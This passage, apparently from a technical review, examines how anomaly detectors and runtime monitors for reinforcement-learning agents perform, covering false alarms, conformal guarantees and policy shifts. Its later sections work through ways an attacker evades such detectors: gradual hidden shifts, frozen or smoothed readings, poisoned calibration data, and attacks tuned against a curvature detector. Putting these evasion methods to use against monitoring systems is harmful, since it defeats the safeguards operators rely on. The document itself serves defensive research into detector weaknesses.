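Even ACTI's false-positive rate of 12.8% per step is high for continuous use, since a clean 500-step episode would contain about 64 false alarms.

The short delays also need some caution, because false alarms can shorten them. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, even a detector that couldn't recognise the fault would raise its first alarm an average of 19 steps after the fault began. ACTI's delay of 11.1 steps is better than chance, but some of its early alarms were probably due to chance.

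ACTI's advantage over PEDM was largest for weak faults. At the lowest of five severity levels, ACTI had an AUROC of 0.923 and PEDM had 0.827. At the highest levels, the gap was 0.01 to 0.02. ACTI was also faster, taking 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

The researchers then tested which parts of ACTI were responsible. Giving ACTI the action raised its AUROC slightly, by 0.010, and brought the first alarm forward by about six steps. An earlier pilot had suggested an AUROC gain of 0.09, but it used a single agent and compared late steps with early ones.

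ACTI's backward model added nothing measurable, and a version without it did slightly better on a measure that gives more weight to the share of alarms that are correct. More of the gain came from averaging scores over recent steps, which raised the AUROC by 0.040 at the middle level of severity. Without the simpler version for comparison, the researchers would have credited ACTI's success to the wrong component.

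The average of 0.958 leaves out the hardest faults. Before testing any detector, the researchers checked whether they could control the size of each fault in each environment, which prevented them from choosing severities to suit a particular detector. Of 54 combinations of fault and environment, 39 passed. Only four faults (noise, dropouts, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator) passed in all six environments, and the headline figures cover only these four. Delayed readings and dynamics altered for one action each failed in four environments.

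Where the researchers could test the excluded faults, the results were much less impressive:

- Delayed readings: ACTI had an AUROC of about 0.68 on both LunarLander and Breakout. PEDM did better on LunarLander, with 0.733.
- Dynamics altered for one action: no detector exceeded 0.65 on Acrobot. On Breakout, ACTI had 0.894 and PEDM had 0.600.

The result therefore depends more on which faults are tested than on which of the leading detectors is used. All six environments were simulated, every fault began abruptly at a fixed time, and no episode combined several faults.

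### What a two-statistic detector says about the tests

If the faults in a test leave obvious traces, a very simple detector should do well. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) built one in *DEEDEE*. For each sensor, it computes two numbers from the last ten readings. One is their mean, and the other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

similarity = 1.5 × exp(−d / σ²)

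Here d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each earlier one, and σ controls how quickly the similarity falls. If a sensor reads 0.10 nine times and then 0.30, with σ set to 0.5, the similarity falls from 1.5 to about 0.36, while the mean rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. The similarity is therefore better at showing a sudden jump, while the mean is better at showing a lasting shift.

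DEEDEE then uses an isolation forest, a method that splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. DEEDEE averages the resulting scores across sensors. It doesn't take actions as input or model the dynamics.

In twelve tests on CartPole and a simulated robot arm, Aljaafari and colleagues added noise to the observations. The noise at each step depended on the noise at earlier steps, as it might in a failing sensor. DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.855, compared with 0.806 for DEXTER and 0.622 for PEDM. Its lead over DEXTER was larger when the noise changed the environment's state instead of the observations.

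The researchers report that DEEDEE reduces compute by a factor of about 600. This is close to the ratio of its training time to DEXTER's, since DEEDEE trained in about two seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes. PEDM took four minutes, roughly 110 times as long as DEEDEE.

DEEDEE's two statistics are enough to detect sensor noise but often not enough to detect changes in physics. It did much worse when the fault lay in the arm's actions or in an outside force. On four of five severe faults in the Reacher arm, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE's was between 0.65 and 0.72. The exception was a change in the weight of the arm's parts, where DEEDEE scored 0.72 and PEDM 0.56.

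Some of DEEDEE's success may also come from drift, because the tests compared steps before and after the fault in the same episode. On Pusher, another simulated arm, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 on nine of ten faults, whether minor or severe. On the tenth, a severe change in the strength of the actions, it was lower than on the minor version of the same fault. When the researchers removed the similarity and kept only the mean, the AUROC was 0.78 on six different faults. A detector that responded to how much time had passed in the episode could produce this pattern.

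DEXTER provides some evidence against this explanation, because it also summarises short windows and it passed the ACTI study's check for drift, though in other environments. Nobody appears to have repeated DEEDEE's tests with clean twins.

But drift can't fully explain why simple statistics succeed. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, window statistics detected noise almost perfectly even with matched-time evaluation. A high AUROC on noisy sensors is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned the environment's transitions. Delayed readings are a better test, because simple statistics mostly fail on them.

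### Do alarms prevent accidents?

An alarm prevents an accident only if it comes early enough and the operator has a safe response. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested both conditions in *Can you trust your Agent?*, using a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The agent succeeded in 99 of 100 normal episodes. The researchers then changed the task in five ways and ran 100 episodes of each. They counted an episode as dangerous if the robot dropped the box on the floor, or on the table from more than 10 centimetres.

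The detectors looked good by AUROC, the usual measure. PEDM and a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each state with those in the training data, both averaged 0.90. A recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead averaged 0.89.

The researchers then worked out how early an alarm had to come to be useful. They replayed each dangerous episode and froze the robot's motors one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on until freezing prevented the drop. On average, the robot had to stop between 10 and 20 steps in advance, depending on the change. An alarm counted as successful only if it came before the last moment when freezing would have worked.

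| Change | Dangerous drops in 100 episodes | Drops that freezing could prevent | Drops that PEDM flagged in time | Episodes without a drop in which PEDM raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
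| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 65% | 81% |

PEDM flagged 65% of dangerous drops in time, more than either of the other detectors. It also raised an alarm in 81% of the episodes without a drop. These alarms were correct in the sense that the box had changed, but a robot that froze at every alarm would have abandoned many tasks it could have completed safely.

The threshold adds to this problem because Haider and colleagues set it so that 1% of clean steps trigger an alarm. If the steps are independent, a clean episode of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

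The best detector depended on the change. For the sphere, all three had AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98, but PEDM flagged 81% of drops in time and the nearest-neighbour detector only 58%. A sphere looks like a box in the robot's readings until the robot touches it, so the first detectable difference is in the dynamics. When the box started near the edge of the table, the nearest-neighbour detector flagged 92% of drops in time and PEDM 75%, because the box's position was unusual from the start but the dynamics were unchanged.

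Freezing the motors could have prevented 151 of the 198 dangerous drops. Most of the others involved the moving box, which kept moving after the robot stopped. Even a perfect detector would need a better fallback in such cases. These results were calculated from replayed episodes, because the detectors did not control the robot.

Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026) let an alarm stop a real robot. Their system, *SentryVLA*, monitors π0, a predecessor of the π0.5 model. It records the internal values of π0's neural network during successful runs, then pauses the robot if the current values are too far from that range. It is therefore not a transition detector, but its results show what an alarm can achieve.

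In one trial, the researchers gave a robot arm tasks at the edge of its workspace. Without the monitor, all 20 runs ended in a protective stop, in which the robot's own safety system shuts it down. With the monitor, four did, and the monitor halted the other 16 before the arm entered the dangerous region. This made the failures less abrupt, but the halted robot still didn't complete its task. A separate part of the system, which chooses among ten proposed actions, raised the share of tasks completed from 56% to 73% in simulation.

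Every unmonitored run in the workspace trial failed, so the trial can't show how often the monitor would stop a run that was going to succeed. Some evidence comes from simulation, where Lyu and colleagues tested the monitor on 600 runs of another robot model, OpenVLA-OFT. Of these runs, 574 succeeded and 26 failed. The monitor classified 93.4% correctly, compared with 95.7% for a monitor that never raised an alarm. If the 93.4% covers all 600 runs, the monitor made about 40 errors. At most 26 of them could be missed failures, so at least about 14 were false alarms on successful runs.

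The monitor's accuracy was 82.5% for π0, which failed much more often. How well it predicted failure also depended heavily on the task. In a separate test on familiar tasks, its AUROC was 0.982 for handling different objects but only 0.555 for tasks that depended on where objects were.

### Faults are not attacks

The faults in these tests were random or followed a fixed rule. An attacker can instead search for the reading that does the most damage while keeping the detector's score low. Random noise is a particularly weak substitute for such an attack. At full severity in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the noise on each sensor is as large as that sensor's normal variation over an episode, whereas attacks usually make much smaller changes.

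The agent also never acted on most of the false readings. Mittag and colleagues added noise, dropouts, shuffled values, shifts and delays to finished recordings, in which the agent had responded to the correct readings. Three of the four faults behind ACTI's headline result work the same way. The detector can therefore use the mismatch between reading and action, which a real attack would remove. But a real attack could provide other clues, because bad actions may take the agent to unfamiliar places. We can't tell from these tests which effect would be larger.

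None of these comparisons included a GAN's discriminator, so we also don't know how one would compare with the other detectors. Adding one to *OOD-RL-Bench* should be fairly easy, because the benchmark only requires a detector to learn from clean trajectories and return a score for each step. Adding a realistic attack would take more work, because it would have to alter the readings while the agent was running. For each environment, a developer would need to write code that passes the false readings to the agent.

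## How do the agent's own actions mislead the detector?

A threshold set on clean recordings works only while later clean data resemble those recordings. An agent's clean data often change, because each action influences what the agent observes next. A new policy or an unusual situation can therefore change the data even though the environment works as before.

In CartPole, a push to the right moves the cart, which changes the next readings and so the next push. Consecutive readings are therefore closely related, and a small change in the policy can move a whole episode to another part of the track. By contrast, when a camera inspects bottles on a production line, the photographs are roughly independent samples because one bottle's photograph has no effect on the next bottle.

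With no attacker present, the chain-rule split of a tuple's probability becomes

p(s, o, a, o') = d(s) · p(o | s) · π(a | o) · p(o' | s, a)

where d(s) is how often the policy visits state s. The sensor fixes p(o | s) and the environment fixes p(o' | s, a), but d and π depend on the policy. Its occupancy is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there.

### False alarms in legitimate new situations

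A discriminator trained on whole tuples responds to how often the agent visits each state, d, as well as to the dynamics. Suppose the cart is in a central zone in half of the clean recordings and in a zone near the end of the track in 0.1% of them. The negatives are random noise, with 10% in each zone. Within either zone, a correct next reading is 20 times as likely in the environment as among the negatives, and the sensor and action factors make no difference. A tuple with a correct next reading is then 100 times as likely in the recordings as among the negatives if the cart is in the central zone, but only a fifth as likely if it is near the end of the track.

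| Zone | Share of clean tuples | Share of negatives | Density ratio | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 50% | 10% | 5 × 20 = 100 | 0.99 |
| Near the end | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 0.17 |

If the developer retrains the agent and it now balances the pole near the end of the track, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 raises a false alarm at every step there.

The same can happen without a new policy. Haider and colleagues point out that a situation can be unknown because the agent explored too little in training or has a new task. A robot arm that throws boxes visits entirely different states from one that picks them up, even in the same environment.

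The test with a box near the edge of the table comes close to this case. The arm still completed the task in 89 of 100 episodes, compared with 99 normally, but the nearest-neighbour detector, which checks single states, raised an alarm in 86% of the episodes without a dangerous drop. PEDM, which checks the dynamics, did so in 52%, though some of its alarms were probably due to its threshold. The unusual positions also increased dangerous drops from none to 12, so an operator might have wanted some of these warnings.

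A detector of dynamics can also mistake a new policy for a new environment if it doesn't receive the action as input. Suppose the old CartPole policy always pushes left at a certain reading, which lowers the velocity by about 0.2, and the new policy pushes right, which raises it by about 0.2. A model trained only on the old policy's readings will still predict the decrease, so it will be wrong by about 0.4. ACTI did almost as well without the action, but Mittag and colleagues fitted a separate detector to each fixed policy, so their result doesn't show how much the action would help after a policy change.

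### No alarm in unfamiliar places

A developer can remove d from the score by training the detector with shuffled next observations or by subtracting a second classifier's output. The detector then tests only whether the next observation, o', follows from the rest of the tuple, so it may not flag cases where the agent is in a situation it has never learned to act in.

In CartPole, for example, the cart's motion doesn't depend on its position, so a cart 2.2 units from the centre moves just as predictably as one in the middle. An agent that never went beyond 0.5 in training may act badly at 2.2, yet every transition would look normal until the episode ends at 2.4. An attacker could steer the agent there with false readings and then stop. The readings would be accurate from then on, but the agent would still be in a position it never encountered in training.

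*Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that drives over a shelf someone has moved. Products fall off, block the agent's way and damage it. Each event obeys ordinary physics, but together they create a situation that the agent never trained for.

Mittag and colleagues built their familiarity score to close this gap. Adding it to ACTI did not help on average, and it delayed the first alarm by about five steps. But none of the four faults in that comparison isolates the problem. Three alter the readings directly, and the fourth, a stuck actuator, breaks the link between the command and the movement, which a transition detector can pick up.

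### One detector for both problems

Prashant and colleagues name the two situations. In state-based OOD execution, the agent reaches a state it rarely met in training, or one where the results of its actions are very random. In environment-based OOD execution, the transition probabilities have changed.

COTD, the detector from Prashant and colleagues, is meant to recognise both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. It uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a few random numbers and rebuild it from those numbers and the previous state. A network usually rebuilds common transitions well and rare ones badly, so the error should rise in both cases. The networks don't receive the action, because Prashant and colleagues assume a fixed policy.

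The experiment used four environments, each with 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with randomly disturbed actions and 500 with altered physics. The test of state-based detection compared transitions in familiar, predictable states with those in rare, unpredictable ones, such as a pendulum swinging at high speed. The table shows the AUROCs, with disturbed actions and altered physics averaged under "changed environment". UBOOD is an earlier detector based on the agent's own uncertainty.

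| Environment | COTD, rare states | UBOOD, rare states | COTD, changed environment | PEDM, changed environment | DEXTER, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant | 0.936 | 0.877 | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.823 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.755 | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

COTD had the best average for changed environments in all four cases, but when only the actions were disturbed, DEXTER did better than COTD in every environment except LunarLander.

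The AUROC of 0.936 for rare states on Ant is a success if the detector is meant to warn that the agent has entered a state it isn't prepared for. For detecting attackers, the same figure suggests that the detector would often raise false alarms when the agent entered legitimate but unusual states. The operator can't tell from the score alone whether the agent is under attack or in an unusual state.

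The states in the test were both rare and unpredictable, so the test doesn't show whether COTD would recognise a rare state in which every step is easy to predict, like the cart at 2.2. Prashant and colleagues also didn't alter any observations.

### When the current observation is already false

A detector without a trusted state checks the next observation, o', against the previous one, o. If an attacker has already altered o, the detector may compare two false observations.

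Suppose the cart moves 0.01 to the right at each step. An attacker slowly raises the reported position until it is 0.05 too high, then removes the shift just before the last reading.

| Step | True position | Reported o | Reported o' | Expected o' | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

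The detector raises no alarm while both readings are false, but it raises one at step 3, when the correct reading arrives. An attacker who lowered the shift as slowly as they raised it could avoid this alarm too.

The late alarm can cause further damage if the defence replaces flagged observations with its own predictions. It would discard the correct reading of 0.13 and use 0.18 instead. If it then computes its next prediction from 0.18, it will get 0.19 and reject the correct reading of 0.14 too, so the error continues after the attack has ended.

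The shift stays hidden because the cart's position doesn't affect its motion. But the pole's angle affects how the pole moves, so with CartPole's standard constants, an angle reading that is 0.05 radians too high makes the expected rotation speed wrong by about 0.016 radians per second at each step. To hide this error, the attacker would have to alter the reported rotation speed too.

A trusted state would expose the position shift at every step, but trusted sensors often measure something other than position. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) simulates an aircraft that uses a camera to estimate its heading and its distance from the centre of the runway, and assumes that its speed measurement is always accurate. The speed is useful in an emergency, but it can't reveal that the aircraft is two metres to the left of the camera's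 estimate.

### When an alarm changes the data

Operators usually want an alarm to trigger a response, such as slowing the robot down or switching it to a safer policy. Either response changes the distribution of states and actions the agent visits, which changes the data the detector receives next.

Suppose a delivery robot drops to half speed after each alarm and returns to full speed after ten steps without one. If the clean recordings contain only full-speed driving, slow driving looks unfamiliar to a whole-tuple discriminator. One false alarm slows the robot, the slow driving sets off another alarm, and the robot may never speed up again. A developer can reduce this risk by also recording clean data at half speed.

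If the robot stops at every alarm, the operator also can't tell from the log how many alarms were unnecessary, because the operator doesn't find out whether the robot would have failed had it continued.

Tests often avoid this loop. Prashant and colleagues ended each episode at the first alarm, and Haider and colleagues worked out the effect of their alarms from replayed episodes.

Sinha and colleagues designed the alarm and the response together. At each step, their controller plans a normal route and an emergency route that doesn't need the unreliable sensor, and the first action must work for both. In one simulation, a drone that might lose its vision has to cross a road. It slows down before the road until it finds an emergency landing site it can reach on the far side. A simpler controller, which planned the landing only after the vision failed, brought the drone down in the unsafe zone.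 An attacker could exploit such a response by setting off the alarm, so the response has to be safe even when the alarm is false.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate, provided the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Suppose a developer has 99 scores from clean data and a new clean score arrives. The new score has a 5% chance of being among the five highest of the 100, so an alarm for those five ranks has a 5% false-positive rate, whatever model produced the scores.

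Even under ideal conditions, the method can't support a guaranteed false-positive rate below 1/(n + 1) with n clean scores, according to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). With 99 clean scores, for example, the lowest rate it can support is 1%.

It also covers only false alarms, not missed attacks, yet Prashant and colleagues describe a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ, where the developer chooses δ. They sort the clean errors and set the threshold at the error a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks have errors at or above that threshold.

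With δ = 0.05, about 95% of clean errors lie above the threshold, so a detector with one network would raise a false alarm on about 95% of clean steps. With five networks whose errors were independent, the rate would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false positives.

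For one network, the guarantee holds if anomalous transitions produce errors at least as large as clean ones. The detector then catches 95% of anomalies because it flags at least 95% of all transitions. Setting δ to 0.95 would reduce false alarms to 5%, but it would also reduce the guaranteed detection rate to 5%. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore no better than that of random alarms raised equally often. The guarantee is even weaker with five networks, because an anomaly's error has to exceed the threshold in all of them. COTD's good AUROCs show that anomalies often did produce larger errors in the tests, but they don't confirm the guarantee because AUROC doesn't depend on δ.

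An attacker can break the assumption by choosing readings with unusually small errors. If a valve sometimes sticks, clean operation includes a few "closed" readings that the networks reconstruct poorly. An attacker who always reports "open" would produce smaller errors than the real valve.

Sinha and colleagues do bound the share of missed faults, but they need recorded faults to do so. Because the steps of one trajectory are related, they take only the first faulty step from each trajectory. If the trajectories are independent, these steps are too. With N recorded faults and a chosen risk δ, the bound is

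chance of a missed fault ≤ δ + 1/(N + 1) + TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of faults in operation differs from that of the recorded faults, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). With 99 recorded faults and δ = 0.05, the bound is 6% when TV is 0. If a new policy raises TV to 0.3, the bound rises to 36%. An attacker who uses a new method can push TV to 1, which raises the bound above 100% and makes it useless.

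### Can recalibration restore the guarantee?

Changing the agent's policy can break the false-alarm guarantee even without an attack. Suppose a detector raises false alarms on 40% of steps near the end of the track and 4.3% elsewhere. Its overall false-alarm rate is 5% for a policy that spends 2% of its time near the end, but 22% for one that spends half its time there, although the detector and the dynamics are the same. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) warn in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that deployed models often violate exchangeability, for example when the data drift over time.

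One repair is to weight the old calibration scores. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes the basic rule, which multiplies each score's weight by the ratio of its input's new probability to its old one. In the example, a score from near the end would count 0.50/0.02 = 25 times, and a score from elsewhere 0.50/0.98 = 0.51 times. This restores the guarantee if we know the ratios exactly and the relationship between inputs and results hasn't changed. It can't help with places the old policy never visited, because they have no scores to weight.

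In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratios. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this is especially difficult with many variables and that estimation errors invalidate the guarantee. The repair thus depends on a density ratio, the same quantity that is already hard to estimate with a discriminator.

An agent that keeps learning causes a harder problem, because its new policy depends on the data it has already collected. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift, in which new inputs depend on earlier data but the relationship between inputs and results stays fixed. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle any such dependence. The fully general method requires far too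 much computation, so they derive practical versions for particular cases. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that weighting samples individually doesn't explicitly account for the dependence between them.

The developer could instead recalibrate regularly with recent data. Barber and colleagues show that giving more weight to recent observations can limit the loss when data drift. But recent data from an operating agent may include an attack. Suppose an attacker contributes 50 of 1,000 calibration scores, and all 50 are higher than any clean score. A threshold that passes 95% of the scores then equals the highest clean score, so the detector misses any later attack that scores within the clean range.

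In experiments, *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers among the calibration data usually make the test too cautious, so it raises fewer false alarms than it should and misses more outliers. If the outliers score lower than clean data, the false-alarm rate can rise instead. An attacker who controls some of the calibration data could therefore try to cause either missed attacks or many false alarms. Calibration data go out of date when the agent's policy changes, but new data are safe only if the developer can verify that they are clean.

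### Does reinforcement learning need its own anomaly detection?

Müller and colleagues argue that much of the earlier work was really ordinary anomaly detection, with the agent serving only as a source of data. One detector they criticise judged each observation separately, after the researchers had added noise or inserted observations from another environment. They call for research on anomalies that arise from the environment and change over time, including through the agent's own behaviour. They also want detectors to respond quickly and raise few enough false alarms that operators don't start ignoring the alarms and the agent doesn't keep switching policies.

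False alarms after a policy change and the feedback loop between alarms and behaviour both support this argument, because neither can occur with a fixed set of photographs. Consistent false readings support it less, because they also occur in systems without a learning agent, such as a thermostat that always reads two degrees too high.

Müller and colleagues propose defining the detector's task as recognising whether the agent is in a familiar context. A context is a hidden setting, such as the friction of a road, that determines the possible states and the dynamics. This definition would help when the policy changes, since a new policy on the same road should not cause an alarm. But the detector has to infer the context from the agent's observations, which depend on the policy, so the policy still affects the result. The definition also doesn't help detect an attacker whose readings fit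 a familiar context. Müller and colleagues did not have such attackers in mind, and they consider it unrealistic that an adversary could alter observations directly and use the agent's own network to design the changes.

Later results partly support their criticism. Three of the four faults behind ACTI's main result are noise, dropouts and sudden shifts, which are close to the simple disturbances the critics object to. Detectors that ignore the agent's actions do well on such faults, but in that comparison the researchers did not change the policies after fitting the detectors. Mittag and colleagues trained ten agents in each environment, so a fairer test would need little new data. Running each detector on the clean episodes of the other nine agents would show how many false alarms a new policy causes.

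## Why do perturbations within normal variation go unnoticed?

A detector can miss a false reading because clean operation often produces the same reading. In that case, no detector that judges single steps could do well, however good its training. A detector can also miss a false reading that a better one would catch, either because its network is inaccurate, which better training can fix, or because its score measures the wrong thing.

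### When clean and false readings overlap

Suppose clean readings scatter around the predicted value in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attacker adds a constant δ to each reading. The altered readings then have the same spread, but their centre is δ higher.

The detector raises an alarm when a reading exceeds the prediction by more than a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 5% per step, the threshold has to be 1.645σ. The chance that a false reading crosses it is

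detection rate = Φ(δ/σ − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The AUROC is Φ(δ / (σ√2)).

| Shift | Attacked steps that set off an alarm | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 13% | 0.64 |
| 1σ | 26% | 0.76 |
| 2σ | 64% | 0.92 |
| 3σ | 91% | 0.98 |

No other one-step detector can beat these figures. If r is the gap between the reading and the prediction, the log density ratio between clean and attacked readings is

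log p/q = (δ² − 2δr) / (2σ²)

The density ratio falls steadily as r rises, so ranking readings by it is the same as ranking them by size. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test of the density ratio catches at least as many attacks as any other test with the same false-positive rate. Even a perfect discriminator trained on exactly this attack would miss 87% of 0.5σ shifts.

The rates in the table also apply only to a detector that looks for upward shifts. If the attacker might shift readings either way, the detector has to split its allowed false alarms between the two directions. The detection rate then falls from 91% to 85% for a shift of 3σ, and from 13% to 8% for a shift of 0.5σ.

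Detection depends only on the ratio δ/σ, so an attacker can hide a shift twice as large in an environment with twice the noise. The cart's position sensor, for example, has a σ of 0.01 near the centre of the track and 0.10 near the ends. The detector catches a shift of 0.05 more than 99.9% of the time near the centre, where the shift is 5σ, but 13% of the time near the ends, where it is 0.5σ. An attacker who knows this can wait until the cart is near an end of the track before shifting the reading.

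Prediction errors can hide perturbations in the same way as sensor noise. Suppose the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the detector's random prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. The gaps between predicted and observed values on clean steps then have a standard deviation of about 0.032, and the detector catches a shift of 0.05 only 47% of the time. An accurate predictor would avoid nearly all of these misses, even though they look like the result of overlap between clean and perturbed observations.

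### Small shifts that change a decision

A shift that is small compared with the noise can still do damage if it pushes the reading across a decision boundary. Suppose a delivery robot brakes when its sensor reports an obstacle less than 20 metres away, and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre. When the true distance is 19.75 metres, noise alone pushes the reading above 20 in 40% of cases, and the robot brakes late. If an attacker adds half a metre to the reading, the robot brakes late in 60% of cases. The detector catches 13% of these shifts.

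The same half metre would not change the agent's choice at a distance of 30 metres. An attacker can therefore wait to alter observations until the agent is close to choosing differently.

The total variation distance between the clean and shifted readings is 0.20 here, so the attack can't change the probability of any action in a single decision by more than 20 percentage points. For the same reason, the detector's detection rate can't exceed its false-positive rate by more than 20 points. But the effect on the agent accumulates over repeated decisions. Over ten approaches, the attack raises the average number of late stops from four to six. The evidence of an attack also accumulates, but a one-step detector doesn't combine evidence across decisions.

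An attacker who sees each reading before changing it can add half a metre only to readings between 19.5 and 20 metres. This changes a fifth of all readings and moves them to between 20 and 20.5 metres. The robot again brakes late in 60% of cases. None of the altered readings crosses the alarm threshold of 21.4 metres, so the alarm rate stays at 5%.

### Readings that are too normal

A false reading can also be closer to the detector's prediction than a real one. Suppose a water tank fills by 0.01 metres per minute, and its level sensor's noise has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.1 metres. An attacker freezes the reported level. Each minute, the detector predicts a level 0.01 metres above the last report, so the frozen reading is off by a tenth of σ. About 92% of clean readings are off by more. A detector that raises an alarm only on large errors misses the attack, and after 100 minutes the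 water is a metre higher than the sensor reports.

A smoothed signal also goes unnoticed. An attacker who always reports the predicted value produces an error of zero, which is the best possible score. Using likelihood instead of prediction error doesn't help, because the predicted value is at the centre of the bell curve, where likelihood is highest.

The problem is clearer with many sensors. Suppose a robot has 100 independent sensors, and the detector divides the gap between each reading and its prediction by that sensor's σ, squares the results and adds them up. On clean steps the total averages 100, and it lies between 70 and 130 about 97% of the time. Readings that exactly match the predictions give a total of zero. They are the single most probable set of readings, but the real robot would almost never produce anything like them. Similarly, if a coin is slightly biased towards heads,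 the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence would almost never occur.

Information theory describes such cases with the idea of typicality. An observation is typical if it is about as improbable as clean observations usually are. A typicality score measures the distance from that average in either direction:

score = | −log p(o' | o, a) − (average of −log p on clean steps) |

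A detector with this two-sided score raises an alarm when a reading is much more or much less surprising than usual.

Flagging gaps that are too small makes the detector miss more large shifts. With one sensor and a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector might allow 2.5% for gaps that are too large and 2.5% for gaps that are too small. The upper threshold then rises from 1.96σ to 2.24σ, so the detector catches 78% of 3σ shifts instead of 85%. The lower threshold is only 0.03σ, so the frozen tank reading, at 0.1σ, still passes. A two-sided score is therefore much more useful with many sensors than with one.

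A discriminator can learn to reject readings that are too normal if its negative examples include frozen or smoothed signals. A noisy sensor almost never reports the same number twice, so this discriminator would give repeated values a low D\*. If the negatives are random noise instead, an ideal discriminator ranks readings by likelihood and accepts the frozen signal.

An attacker can defeat a two-sided score by adding a realistic amount of noise. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Its attack creates false video frames with a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture. Sun and colleagues checked the frames with DIRE, an existing test that has a diffusion model rebuild each picture and treats an unusually small error as a sign that the picture is artificial.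 DIRE flagged 95% to 98% of ordinary generated frames from the games Freeway and Pong, but only 3% to 5% of the attack's frames. Sun and colleagues suspect that steering the frames towards harming the agent raised the rebuilding error to the level of real frames.

### When the detector is wrong

Overlap between normal and perturbed frames can't explain every miss. Suppose a video frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and an attacker raises some pixels and lowers others, each by 0.1σ. A detector given the pattern could add the errors at the raised pixels and subtract those at the lowered ones. The attack would shift this total by 0.1 × √7,056 = 8.4 standard deviations, so the detector would catch practically every such frame. A detector that only adds up the squared errors would catch about 15% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

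The attacker chooses the pattern, so the detector's designer can't know it in advance. But the pattern isn't arbitrary, because the attacker usually has to search for a weakness in the agent's policy to mislead the agent with tiny changes, and this search can leave traces.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, built a detector that looks for these traces. It examines the policy's response to a reading and ignores the transition. The starting point is a cost that is low when the policy is confident in its preferred action a\*:

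J(o) = −log π(a\* | o)

The detector makes a small change η to the reading, in a direction based on the cost's gradient, and compares the new cost with a straight-line extrapolation:

L = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

L measures the curvature of the cost function. It is usually negative on clean readings and tends to be higher on altered ones, because the attacker's search stops where small further changes no longer help, and if the cost function curved strongly downward there, a small change would still help. The detector records the mean and standard deviation of L on clean steps and raises an alarm when a new value is too far from the mean in either direction.

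Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on seven Atari games, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean steps. It caught between 71% and 99% of observations altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, depending on the game. That attack was one of the hardest of the six to detect. They then modified it to try to evade detection as well.

| Game | Caught when the attack ignores the detector | Caught when the attack targets the detector |
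|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Riverraid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

The average detection rate fell from 86% to 63%, a large loss. An older detector, designed for image classifiers, did far worse against a different evasion method that had already defeated it on images. Its detection rate fell below 2% in all six games tested, while the curvature detector still caught at least 86% of those attacks.

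As the attacks became harder to detect, they also changed the agent's action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reported only attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the agent's performance, so an attacker willing to do less damage could probably be harder to detect than those in the table. A stronger search might also find attacks that are both harmful and hard to detect, so the figures in the last column are optimistic for the defender.

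### Plausible values, implausible changes

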